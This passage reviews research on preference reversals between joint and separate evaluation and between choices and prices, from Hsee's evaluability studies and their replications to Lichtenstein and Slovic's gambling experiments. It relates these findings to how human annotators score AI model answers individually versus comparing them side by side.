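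The sentence giving the range of distortion values helped mainly the students who saw only one changer, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts. In separate evaluation, a $44 advantage for S became a $45 advantage for J, a swing of $89. In joint evaluation, J's advantage grew by only $12, from $24 to $36. If the sentence had simply persuaded students that distortion mattered, those who saw both changers should have reacted just as strongly, since they read the same sentence. The difference between these two shifts is the most direct evidence for evaluability in these experiments.

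Hsee also checked whether the range had changed how well students thought they could evaluate distortion. On the four-point evaluability scale he also used for the programmers, the average for distortion rose from 1.98 to 2.53, while the average for disc capacity stayed at about 3.2. Distortion remained harder to evaluate than capacity, yet the reversal disappeared. The range probably worked so well because the two values lay near its opposite ends. If students had read that distortion ran from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent, both changers would have seemed to sound good, and the reversal might have survived.

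In a study of televisions, Hsee instead tried to create a reversal. TV A scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, while TV B scored 40 and 18. The 98 students were first told only that higher numbers were better, and they offered more for TV A whether they saw it alone or beside TV B, although the gap in separate evaluation was not reliable. Hsee then told them that the warranty figure was its length in months. Students who saw both sets still offered more for TV A, but those who saw one set now offered more for TV B. Making the warranty easier to evaluate had produced the reversal, although the gap in separate evaluation was again weak (*p* = .12). The design is also looser than the CD study's, because the same students answered before and after the explanation, always in that order.

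To decide whether a reversal was statistically reliable, Hsee used the difference between two gaps:

$$D = (J_{\text{together}} - S_{\text{together}}) - (J_{\text{alone}} - S_{\text{alone}})$$

Each symbol stands for the average price that students offered. For the programmers, *D* is $2,000 − (−$5,900) = $7,900. Dividing *D* by its standard error gives a *t* statistic of 4.94, which rules out chance for practical purposes. But *D* can also be large when one gap is wide and the other is close to zero, meaning that people have a clear preference in one mode and hardly any in the other. A true reversal requires two gaps in opposite directions.

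None of the four 1996 studies found both gaps to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The gap that missed this level was the separate one for dictionaries and televisions and the joint one for programmers and CD changers (*p* = .06). But all eight gaps went in the direction the hypothesis predicts, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole set unless other attempts went unpublished. The studies are convincing evidence that evaluation mode changes the relative value of options, but weaker evidence that it reverses the order of preference.

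The questions also differed slightly between joint and separate evaluation. In the television and CD studies, students who saw both products said which one they would pay more for before giving prices. Hsee excluded the six who contradicted themselves. The extra question may have encouraged students to compare the products more closely, but it can't explain why giving the range removed the reversal, because joint evaluators in both information conditions answered it.

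### When one option is better in every respect

When options involve a trade-off, a student who values a neat dictionary over a comprehensive one has made no mistake. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, therefore looked for reversals between options where one was simply worth more. In the first of these experiments, students imagined wanting ice cream on a beach. One vendor served 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other served 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so that the ice cream rose above the rim. Students saw drawings of one serving or both and said how much they would pay.

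A second ice-cream experiment left out the measurements and used life-size drawings, with the larger cup filled exactly to the top. A third experiment used dinnerware in a clearance sale at a shop where sets usually cost $30 to $60. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had 40 pieces: the same 24, six good cups, one good saucer, and two cups and seven saucers that were broken.

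| Experiment | Students | Option J (worth more) | Option S (worth less) | Alone: J and S | Together: J and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, amounts stated | 69 | 8 oz in a 10 oz cup | 7 oz in a 5 oz cup | $1.66 and $2.26 | $1.85 and $1.56 |
| Ice cream, life-size drawings | 98 | Larger cup, level with the rim | Smaller cup, heaped | $1.80 and $2.23 | $2.02 and $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | 104 | 40 pieces, 31 intact | 24 pieces, all intact | $23.25 and $32.69 | $32.03 and $29.70 |

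Students who saw only one option offered more for the smaller amount of ice cream and the smaller set of dishes, while students who saw both offered more for the larger. The difference was statistically reliable in both modes in all three experiments, so they are better evidence of a reversal than the trade-off studies, although a later replication found the joint preference for the larger dinnerware set less reliable. Hsee points out that nobody knowingly preferred the worse option, since the students who undervalued the larger one had never seen the smaller.

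He argues that people who see one option judge it against whatever reference is at hand. Few students know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see that a cup is not full. Students judge the dinnerware against a complete set, so a set with broken saucers looks bad. When students see both options, they compare the two and notice which contains more.

The prices support this. In the second ice-cream experiment, the level cup matched its reference, while the heaped cup exceeded its own. Most of the change between joint and separate evaluation came from the heaped cup, which students valued 42 cents higher when they saw it alone. In the dinnerware experiment, the small set matched its reference and the large one fell short. Most of the change came from the large set, which students valued $8.78 lower when they saw it alone.

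Hsee expected that people in the ice-cream trade would not make this mistake, because they know what 8 ounces is worth without looking at the cup. He also expected the effect to fade if both cups were overfilled, but he tested neither prediction in these experiments.

The dinnerware study has a close parallel in model answers. Suppose one answer makes five correct points, and another makes the same five plus two more correct ones and two errors. An annotator who scores the longer answer alone may mark it down for the errors. If she sees both answers together, she can tell that the longer one contains everything in the shorter one and more. But a reader may believe a false claim, whereas a buyer can throw away a broken saucer. The annotator may therefore be right to give the longer answer a lower score, even though the student is wrong to pay less for the larger set of dishes.

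### Judging an option against its own kind

People can also judge an option against others in its category. Hsee asked 83 students to imagine that a friend had given them a goodbye present before they went to study abroad. For some, the present was a $55 wool coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. For others, it was a $45 wool scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. On a generosity scale from 0 to 6, students rated the friend who gave the scarf 5.63 and the friend who gave the coat 5.00. They had no opinion about whether $45 or $55 was a lot for a present, but they knew that the scarf was near the top of its price range and the coat near the bottom.

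This study had no joint condition, so it shows a misordering in separate evaluation, but the reversal has to be inferred. It also complicates the lesson of the CD changer study, in which telling students the range of an attribute made separate evaluation agree with joint evaluation. In this study, range information caused the misordering because the two presents belonged to different ranges, whereas both CD changers belonged to the same one. Range information helps people rank options judged separately only if they place all the options on the same scale.

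Public problems can belong to different categories too. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, showed 1,441 visitors at a San Francisco science museum newspaper-style headlines about such problems, each followed by a sentence proposing a remedy. Some visitors said how much they would contribute to the remedy through a voluntary entry on their tax return, and others rated the problem's importance or their support for government action. One headline reported that skin cancer was common among farm workers, and another that hunters had nearly wiped out several species of Australian mammal. According to Hsee and colleagues, people favoured the mammals when they judged the problems separately and the farm workers when they judged them together.

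As with cyanide fishing and multiple myeloma, people who saw only one problem seem to have judged it against others of its kind. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) distinguishes reversals between options of different categories from those in Hsee's studies, where comparing the options makes some attributes stand out more.

These experiments with public problems give weaker evidence about mode than the ones with products. In the headline study, each questionnaire that asked for contributions covered 9 to 11 problems, so its separate judgments were partly joint. Kahneman and Ritov presented the comparison as a choice between two problems under a limited budget, which also changed the response scale. An experiment by Irwin and others has the same confound. People chose cleaner air in Denver over a video recorder, but offered more money for the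 video recorder when they judged each separately. They may also have felt that choosing the video recorder would be hard to justify.

An annotator might likewise score a model's courteous refusal highly against other refusals, then find it useless beside an answer that does what the user asked. If this guess is right, scores and side-by-side comparisons might disagree more often when two answers differ in kind than when they differ only in quality.

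### Values that shift without changing places

Evaluation mode can also change how much people like both options without changing their ranking. Hsee and Leclerc (1998), in *Will Products Look More Attractive When Presented Separately or Together?*, ran six experiments with pairs of options of comparable quality. Seeing the options together made both less attractive when both were better than people's natural reference, usually the average product of that type, and more attractive when both were worse.

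Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* quotes Hsee's example of two holidays paid for by an employer, one in Paris and one in Hawaii. Most people would be pleased with either on its own, but someone who has to choose notices that Paris lacks the beach and Hawaii lacks the Eiffel Tower. Both holidays look worse together because each is compared with another good holiday instead of an average one. Two poor products look better together for the same reason. Hsee and colleagues treat this finding as separate from their own theory because it doesn't depend on differences in evaluability.

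The finding matters for scores even though it involves no reversal. Suppose two equally good answers would each get a 6 if annotators scored them alone and a 5 if they scored them side by side. Two equally poor answers to another prompt might each get a 2 alone and a 3 together. The answers in each pair remain tied, but the gap between the good answers and the poor ones shrinks from four points to two. A dataset that mixed the two procedures would also rank a good answer scored alone above an equally good one scored beside another answer. These figures are invented, and Hsee and Leclerc studied products rather than answers, but the direction of the shifts follows from what they found.

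In other experiments, a preference appears in joint evaluation and disappears in separate evaluation. Fox and Tversky found that people prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds only when they see both kinds. Frederick and Fischhoff found that the size of a benefit had more effect on how much people would pay for it when the same people valued several sizes than when different people valued each size. Hsee and colleagues interpret both results in terms of evaluability, though Fox and Tversky held that their effect was specific to ambiguity. The counterpart in annotation would be a tie mismatch, where two answers get equal scores but one clearly wins the comparison. Evaluability predicts tie mismatches at least as readily as strict reversals, because two answers that differ only on a hard-to-evaluate attribute should get equal scores if that attribute has no influence on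 separate scoring.

### From products to pairs of answers

Apart from the museum visitors, nearly everyone in these experiments was a college student. None of the experiments compared novices with people who judge such things professionally. The CD study approximated that comparison by giving some students one sentence about a range, which an expert would know, but expertise involves much more. Participants also didn't pay for anything. A student who named $256 for a CD changer might have looked up what distortion means before spending that much. Annotators are similar, since they rarely bear the consequences of the answer they prefer.

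The options were also much simpler than a paragraph of text. They usually differed on two attributes, each printed as a number or a short phrase, and everyone knew which direction was better. Hsee says the hypothesis applies best when options differ on two distinct attributes and one is much harder to evaluate than the other. A model's answer has many qualities, and the annotator has to find them before she can weigh them. If she misses an error in both modes, it doesn't matter how easy the error is to evaluate.

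In the separate conditions of Hsee's studies, different students judged each option. This prevented them from comparing an option with one they remembered, but it also meant that no one in those groups ranked two options. The reversals are between group averages, so we cannot tell from them what share of people would reverse, and an average can shift because a minority feels strongly. Disagreement between formats in annotation is normally measured as a percentage of pairs, and the laboratory studies have no equivalent figure.

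The experimenters' choice of materials makes that comparison harder still. A reversal occurs only when the gaps on the two attributes are in the right proportion, and Hsee picked grades, numbers of dictionary entries and disc capacities that were likely to produce one. Had Candidate J written 12 programs instead of 70, Candidate S would probably have won in both modes. Pairs of answers sampled from a language model are not selected this way, and many will differ too much or too little for evaluation mode to change the winner. Estimating how often the winner changes would require judging a random sample of pairs in both modes on the same scale.

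## Replications and field studies

Later researchers repeated some of the laboratory experiments with many more people, and others looked for the same pattern among card traders, employers and donors. Their results bear on three claims: that evaluation mode shifts the relative value of two options, that the shift is large enough to reverse their order, and that the shift occurs because some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. A study can establish the first claim without the second, or the first two without the third.

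### The gift study around the world

The largest replication was part of *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which divided 28 published effects into two batches and tested each batch on about 60 groups of participants in many countries. One effect was Hsee's finding that people see a friend who gives a $45 scarf as more generous than one who gives a $55 coat. The researchers adjusted the prices for inflation and converted them to local currency where people were not used to dollars. Each of 7,646 people rated one gift or the other from 0 to 6. The scarf averaged 5.50 and the coat 4.61.

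Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. In this study the gap was 0.89 points and the standard deviation about 1.14, so *d* was 0.78, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.83. In Hsee's original study, *d* was 0.69. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.78 would mean that a random person in the scarf group gave a higher rating than a random person in the coat group about 71 per cent of the time.

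The difference was statistically significant in 89 per cent of the samples, and no sample showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. It was about as large in Western, industrialised countries as elsewhere. Only half of the 28 effects studied clearly replicated, and three-quarters were smaller than in the original studies.

As in Hsee's original study, though, nobody saw both gifts. The result is strong evidence that a cheaper option can get higher ratings when each person sees only one, but it does not test whether seeing both would change people's minds. It might not, because someone who knows both prices could still think it more generous to buy one of the best scarves in a shop than one of the cheapest coats.

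### What happens when people see both

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the gift study and two experiments that did have a joint condition, the ice cream with stated amounts and the dinnerware. They registered their plan before collecting data from 403 participants. In the table below, the separate-evaluation figures measure how strongly people favoured the less valuable option, and the joint-evaluation figures measure how strongly they favoured the more valuable one. Brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

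| Experiment | Alone, original | Alone, replication | Together, original | Together, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 0.70 | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.26) | – | – |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.56) | 0.92 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.02) | 0.37 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |

The replication figures for joint evaluation use a variant of *d* that divides the average difference between each person's answers for the two options by the standard deviation of those differences. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with those for separate evaluation.

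All three separate-evaluation effects replicated, though the one for ice cream was less than half its original size. The joint-evaluation effects were weaker. People who saw both servings of ice cream still valued the larger one more, so that experiment reproduced the full reversal. People who saw both sets of dinnerware favoured the larger one only slightly, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The dinnerware result supports a shift from a clear preference for the smaller set to almost no preference, but not a reversal.

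One of the replicators discussed this pattern in *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk to the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. The surprising part of Hsee's result had replicated, but there was weaker support for the obvious part, that people who see both options prefer more to less. The speaker suggested that this might count against the supposed mechanism.

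A tie in joint evaluation is not a serious problem for evaluability if the options involve a trade-off. In the algebra given earlier, it would mean that *j*, the factor for the hard attribute in joint evaluation, had risen just enough for the two advantages to cancel out. A tie counts more against evaluability in the dinnerware case, because the larger set contains every piece in the smaller one, and anyone who compared them piece by piece should have valued the larger set more. Perhaps participants did not compare the sets that closely, or perhaps the broken pieces made them doubt the quality of the rest. Either way, seeing both sets did not make the larger one clearly more attractive.

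Children can make this mistake even when they see both options. Parrish and Sandgren found in 2023 that children aged 3 to 9 sometimes preferred a small group of desirable items to a larger group that included less desirable ones.

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, found another shift without a reversal when they repeated Hsee's study of the two programmers. They recruited 896 Americans online for a set of seven replications. Participants who saw one candidate again favoured the one with better grades and less experience (Hedges' *g*, a measure almost identical to *d*, was 0.47, 0.30 to 0.63). Participants who saw both valued them about equally (*g* = 0.05, −0.12 to 0.21). Wong and Feldman counted this as a successful replication because they were testing whether joint evaluation shifts judgments towards experience, which does not require a reversal.

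The joint preferences that faded in these replications were originally fairly weak. The separate preferences in both studies were stronger and replicated.

Wong and Feldman also had participants pick a salary from a list that rose in steps of $10,000, while Hsee's students named their own figure. A small joint preference might not show up on such a coarse scale. The grades may also have meant something different to the new participants, because Hsee's students were used to a five-point scale, while most American universities use a four-point one, on which 3.0 is respectable.

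*Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later*, a commentary on a replication of a different psychology experiment, argues that even close replications can mislead if the materials have changed meaning over time. This may also be true of the materials about the programmers. But if a reversal disappears when the pay scale or the participants change, researchers should not expect to find one in every pair of model answers with a similar trade-off.

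### Card traders and employers

*Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (List, 2002) reports a field experiment that closely resembled the dinnerware study but used sports cards and bidders trading in a real market. According to a summary on WonderHowTo, a website of practical tips, one set of cards showed top players, and the other contained the same cards plus a few of lesser players. One group saw both sets and bid on each, while two other groups each saw and bid on one set. People who saw both bid more for the larger set, but among those who saw only one, the people offered the smaller set bid more.

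This experiment supports both a shift and a reversal. Everyone answered with a bid, so a change of response scale cannot explain the result. The experiment also suggests that the reversal can persist when people have something at stake.

List found the same undervaluing of the larger set among professional dealers, which is harder to explain with the evaluability hypothesis. Hsee had expected professional knowledge to protect people in the ice-cream trade from this mistake, and a card dealer should likewise know that adding a cheap card to a set cannot lower its value. Perhaps dealers know the prices of single cards but have less idea what a mixed set will sell for. The hypothesis could then still hold, but only if knowing an attribute's parts does not make the whole easy to evaluate. Dealers may also have seen the ordinary cards as a sign that the seller had padded the set.

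Market experience weakens some anomalies. The best evidence is that the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up tends to shrink as they trade. Other anomalies seem to last longer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that arbitrary numbers kept influencing people's valuations in repeated markets.

The difference may come from feedback. A dealer who bids too little for a mixed set loses it and may never learn that he undervalued it. Annotators usually get even less feedback, since their scores are not tested by resale. An annotator who has scored thousands of answers one at a time may know the usual range of quality very well and still undervalue every long answer that contains a few weak points. If so, experience would make her scores more consistent without bringing them closer to her side-by-side choices.

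Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) had participants act as employers whose earnings depended on how well their hires performed. Employers who considered one candidate at a time relied more on gender stereotypes, while those who compared candidates relied more on each candidate's past performance. Past performance was the better guide, so employers who compared candidates also earned more.

This result supports the idea that the evaluation mode changes what people pay attention to, even when they are paid to judge well. It also fits the evaluability hypothesis, because a stereotype gives an employer an instant, though unfair, standard for judging one candidate, while a test result is easier to interpret beside another. But changing only the mode cannot show that this is why the employers behaved differently. Comparing two people may make employers think harder, or make it more awkward to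 choose the weaker one.

Other studies of hiring have found effects of evaluation mode. Wong and Feldman cite one on candidates' salaries and another on the age and gender diversity of the people selected. They count both as successful conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different materials.

### Adding a third option

Most of these studies use only two options. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) describes three studies that added a third option to the classic pairs to create a context effect, in which the presence of one option changes how attractive the others seem. In the first two studies, the third option changed the reversal between joint and separate evaluation.

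A known context effect could cause this. Suppose the two programmers are joined by one who has written 65 programs and has a grade average of 2.8. He is worse than Candidate J on both counts, so nobody should hire him, but he makes J look good by comparison. Adding a candidate with 8 programs and an average of 4.7 instead would do the same for Candidate S. J might then win in one set of three and S in the other, although neither had changed.

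The result of joint evaluation can depend on which other options are shown, so researchers have no single joint result to compare with separate evaluation. This complicates comparing scores with choices of model answers, since some interfaces show two answers and others show more. If a group of six answers includes a clumsy copy of one good answer, the good answer may look better than it would beside a single strong rival. Scores that disagree with choices among six answers may therefore still agree with choices between two.

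### Is evaluability the cause?

Testing why the effect occurs requires measuring how easily people can judge each attribute or changing what they know, as Hsee did with the CD changers. Klein and colleagues, Vonasch and colleagues, and Wong and Feldman all repeated other experiments, so their replications provide considerable evidence on whether the effect exists but much less on why.

Studies in medicine and charity show shifts in the direction that evaluability predicts. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports three studies with 500 participants in total, the last of which varied the evaluation mode. Participants judged the ethics of cancer treatment programmes, some better at saving lives and others better at sparing patients from suffering. They gave more weight to survival when they saw two programmes side by side than when they saw them one after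 another. People who see programmes in turn can still compare later ones with earlier ones, so the gap would probably have been wider if each person had seen only one.

The same paper describes a study of how people choose health-care providers. Travel distance, which is easy to judge alone, predicted people's judgments better when they saw providers one at a time, while success rate, which is harder to judge alone, mattered more when they saw providers together. The paper also describes a project by Erlandsson on aid programmes. When people rated the programmes one at a time, they gave them similar ratings however many people each would help, but the number of lives saved had a large effect when they rated the programmes side by side.

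*The evaluability bias in charitable giving* applied the same reasoning to donations. Most people can judge a charity's overhead ratio, the share of its money spent on administration, but few know how many lives a given sum should save. The researchers predicted that people shown one charity would give more if its overheads were low, and that people shown two would give more to the one that saved more lives for the money.

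In all these cases, the evaluability hypothesis predicts that numbers that are hard to interpret alone will matter more when people can compare them. The theory that comparing options makes people think more carefully about numbers makes the same prediction. To tell the two apart, researchers need to check whether comparison made the attribute easier to evaluate.

*The Closing-the-Gap Effect* made that check with charitable projects at different distances from their fundraising goals. Donors who saw the projects together rated the one farthest from its goal as more in need than the one closest to it (5.92 against 4.70). Among donors who saw only one project, the two received similar ratings (5.84 against 5.59), and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also asked how easy it was to evaluate each project's need. Donors found the closest project's need easier to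 evaluate when they saw the projects together than when they saw it alone (4.95 against 4.41). Seeing the projects together made no reliable difference for the farthest project or the middle one.

Comparison made only one of the three projects, the closest, easier to evaluate. Nearly all the shift in perceived need also came from that project, whose perceived need fell by 0.89 when donors could see the others. The perceived need of the farthest project rose by only 0.08. This match gives evaluability some support, but it rests on a single small change in ease, and people may not be good at reporting how well they can evaluate something. A donor who sees one charity may find it easy to say that it needs money without noticing that she would say the same of almost any charity.

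## Reversals caused by the response scale

Psychologists found preference reversals in gambling 25 years before Hsee asked students how much they would pay for programmers and dictionaries. They attributed these reversals to the response scale rather than the evaluation mode, and some occur even when people see both options throughout. In the best-known experiments, on bets, the scale and the mode changed together, so there is some doubt about the cause.

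### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, started from their earlier finding that people who chose between bets, or rated how attractive bets were, relied mainly on the chances of winning and losing. People who put a price on bets relied mainly on the amounts of money. It should therefore be possible to design two bets so that people choose one but put a higher price on the other. This is one of the pairs they designed.

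| | Outcome if it wins | Outcome if it loses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value is the average result over many plays. For the long shot it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94, almost the same as for the likely bet.

In their first experiment, 173 male students looked at several such pairs and picked the bet they would rather play from each. After about an hour of other work they saw the same bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. No real money changed hands. The students chose the likely bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher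 price on the likely bet only 6 per cent of the time. Most students (127) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the likely bet.

Indifference between the bets does not explain these reversals. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the likely bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they then reversed and 3.06 if they did not.

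Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students played for real winnings. They made each choice and named each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to produce an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet, and otherwise he played it. A student who inflated his price could end up playing a bet he would rather have sold. The students still reversed in 56 per cent of the cases in which they had chosen the likely bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later reported reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that would lose money on average.

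Economists were sceptical, and Grether and Plott (1979) designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". One group of participants received a flat seven dollars, while the other played or sold a bet for real. Braga reports that 56 per cent of choices of the likely bet conflicted with the prices in the first group and 70 per cent in the second, so real stakes did not reduce the reversals. It also made little difference to ask for the exact sum that would be as good as the bet, which avoided the word "sell" and any bargaining it might have prompted. In a later experiment, Reilly told participants the expected value of each bet, which reduced the reversals, though they remained common.

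### Procedure invariance

Procedure invariance is the assumption that how people are asked for their preferences does not change the order of those preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic note that utility theory, the standard economic account of decisions, implies it. If choices, prices and ratings depend on the same underlying values, they must all rank two bets the same way. Nowlis and Simonson explain that market researchers traditionally assumed it too, expecting the share of consumers who rate brand A above brand B to be similar to the share who choose A over B. Anyone who treats scores and comparisons of model answers as interchangeable makes the same assumption.

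A reversal does not automatically refute procedure invariance. Suppose a woman chooses the likely bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at $7 and the likely bet at $3.50. If her prices are accurate, she finds the long shot as good as $7 and the likely bet as good as $3.50. She prefers $7 to $3.50, so she should have chosen the long shot. Her preferences may run in a circle, which economists call intransitive preference. Or her prices may not express the same preferences as her choices, in which case procedure invariance fails.

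Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash that lay between the two prices. The woman might choose between each bet and $3.80, and her two choices would show where the inconsistency came from.

| Long shot or $3.80? | Likely bet or $3.80? | What her answers mean |
|---|---|---|
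| Long shot | $3.80 | Her choices are circular |
| $3.80 | $3.80 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Likely bet | She underpriced the likely bet |
| $3.80 | Likely bet | She mispriced both bets |

In the second row, for example, she takes $3.80 over a bet she had priced at $7. Her choices are consistent (cash first, then the likely bet, then the long shot), so the error must be in the price.

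Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main cause of the reversals was a failure of procedure invariance, especially the overpricing of long shots, and that intransitive preference could not adequately explain them. They also rejected some economists' suspicion that the reversals came from violations of certain axioms of expected utility theory about how people value lotteries. The economists had suspected this because the random-offer method of getting honest prices works as intended only if people obey those axioms.

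### Why people overprice the long shot

The standard explanation is scale compatibility, the principle that an attribute gets more weight when it matches the response scale. A price is in money, so the amount a bet could win affects its price more than it affects a choice between bets, where no attribute matches the response better than the others.

Lichtenstein and Slovic describe one way this could happen. People price a bet by starting with the amount to win and adjusting it down for the chance of not winning. If they stop too early, they overprice long shots most, because those prices need the largest adjustment. Suppose they go only three-quarters of the way down to the expected value. The price of the likely bet should fall 5 cents from $4, but it ends at $3.96, a cent too high. The price of the long shot should fall $12.06 from $16, but it ends just under $7, about $3 too high. The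 fraction is invented, but the size of the error is realistic. In the first experiment, students priced long shots an average of $3.56 above their expected value and likely bets 7 cents below.

A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports the idea that prices and choices depend on different attributes. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the likely bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03). Their choices were instead related to the possible losses, which had no such effect on prices.

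The students in this second experiment named the most they would pay to play a bet instead of the least they would accept to give it up. Their prices for long shots were close to the expected value, and they reversed in about half the cases where they had chosen the likely bet, compared with 83 per cent in the first experiment. The bets also differed, so the comparison is not exact. But both groups answered in money, which suggests that compatibility does not account for all the overpricing. People may also ask for more when they are selling.

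### The two engineers

People tend to choose the option that is better on the attribute they care about most, but they give that attribute less weight when they state how much of one attribute would make up for another. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) calls this the prominence principle.

Hsee and colleagues describe an example in which a company needs a production engineer. Candidate A has a technical score of 86 and a human relations score of 76. Candidate B has 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them picked Candidate A. Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same two candidates with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their answers typically implied that they would have preferred Candidate B if they had seen all four scores.

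Candidate A is 8 points ahead of Candidate B on technical skill and 15 points behind on human relations. Anyone who chooses A treats a technical point as worth more than 15 ÷ 8, or about 1.9, human relations points. If A's human relations score is missing and a participant fills in 80 to make the two candidates equally attractive, she treats a technical point as worth only 11 ÷ 8, or about 1.4, human relations points. At that rate, the real Candidate A, with a human relations score of 76, is less attractive than Candidate B.

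One explanation for this reversal is that people look for a reason when they choose, and "she is the better engineer" is a good one, whereas matching requires them to work out how much of one attribute makes up for less of the other. Evaluation mode cannot explain the reversal, because both tasks show the two candidates side by side. Scale compatibility does not obviously explain it either, since both attributes are scores on the same kind of scale.

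Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared several ways of responding to pairs of options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched the options or gave a value in money. Ratings gave results in between. If this also holds for model answers, scores from 1 to 7 should differ from choices in the same direction as matching does, but by less.

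### Ratings and choices with every product in view

In *Attribute–Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, Nowlis and Simonson (1997) had some consumers rate products and others choose between them, which is a closer parallel to scores and comparisons. In the microwave experiment described earlier, those who chose favoured the cheaper Goldstar and those who rated favoured the more expensive Panasonic, although both groups saw all the products at once.

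Nowlis and Simonson explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of attribute. Price is a comparable attribute because it is easy to see that the Panasonic costs $40 more. Brand is an enriched attribute because the name Panasonic means a good deal on its own, though it is hard to say how much better Panasonic is than Goldstar. Choosing involves comparing the products directly, which gives more weight to comparable attributes, while rating involves considering each product individually, which gives more weight to enriched ones. Nowlis and Simonson found reversals in a series of studies, including with other tasks and other attributes of both kinds.

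This account resembles the evaluability hypothesis, since in both, attributes that are easier to judge side by side get more weight in comparisons. The two make different predictions about familiar attributes. Most shoppers know roughly what a microwave costs, so the evaluability hypothesis gives no strong reason to expect price to matter more in a choice. Nowlis and Simonson also told people that microwaves cost from $99 to $299, and the reversal was just as strong. Telling people the range of sound distortion had removed the reversal between Hsee's CD changers.

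Hsee and colleagues reply that the two results are compatible, because people already knew about microwave prices and learned little from the range. The $40 gap is also only a fifth of that range, so seeing the range may even have made the gap seem smaller. They accept that a change of scale alone can reverse preferences and that evaluability does not readily explain such reversals. But they point out that prominence cannot explain a reversal that depends on the range of an attribute, because telling students the range did not make sound quality more important to them.

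If Nowlis and Simonson's explanation is right, showing annotators both answers may not remove the disagreement between scores and side-by-side comparisons. Their raters could see every product, yet they seem to have judged each one largely by itself. Similarly, an annotator who sees two answers on the same screen but has to score each one separately may not compare them.

### When the evaluation mode stays the same

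Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between a bet that was likely to win and a long shot, shown together, but price the bets one at a time. Prices for the long shot may have been high because people answered in money, or because they could not see the likely bet at the same time.

Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, varied the evaluation mode and the task separately in two experiments. Participants either chose a gamble to play or set minimum selling prices, and they judged the gambles one at a time or in pairs. The low-variance gambles correspond roughly to the likely bet and the high-variance gambles to the long shot.

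| | Gambles judged separately | Gambles judged in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | High-variance gamble preferred | Low-variance gamble preferred |
| Pricing | High-variance gamble preferred | Low-variance gamble preferred |

The preferred gamble changed with the evaluation mode but not with the response scale. People who priced gambles in pairs favored the same gamble as people who chose between them, so the classic reversal disappeared. On this evidence, the evaluation mode produced the reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic had attributed to the scale.

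The result also changes how to interpret the overpricing that Tversky and colleagues found. Their test shows that people priced the long shot too high relative to their choices, but not that the money scale caused this. If people priced each bet in isolation, as in the usual procedure, the lack of a comparison could also have caused the overpricing.

Schmeltzer and colleagues interpret their findings as support for evaluability, but the direction of the effect is hard to reconcile with the theory. Evaluability predicts that the option favoured in pairs is better on the attribute that is hard to judge alone, which here would be the chance of winning. Yet 99 per cent should be easy to judge alone, because everyone knows that a probability runs from 0 to 100 per cent, whereas whether $16 is a large prize depends on what other bets offer. A defender of the theory could say that people know what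 $16 will buy but have little feeling for a 33 per cent chance. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to ask people how easily they could judge each attribute, as Hsee did with the programmers.

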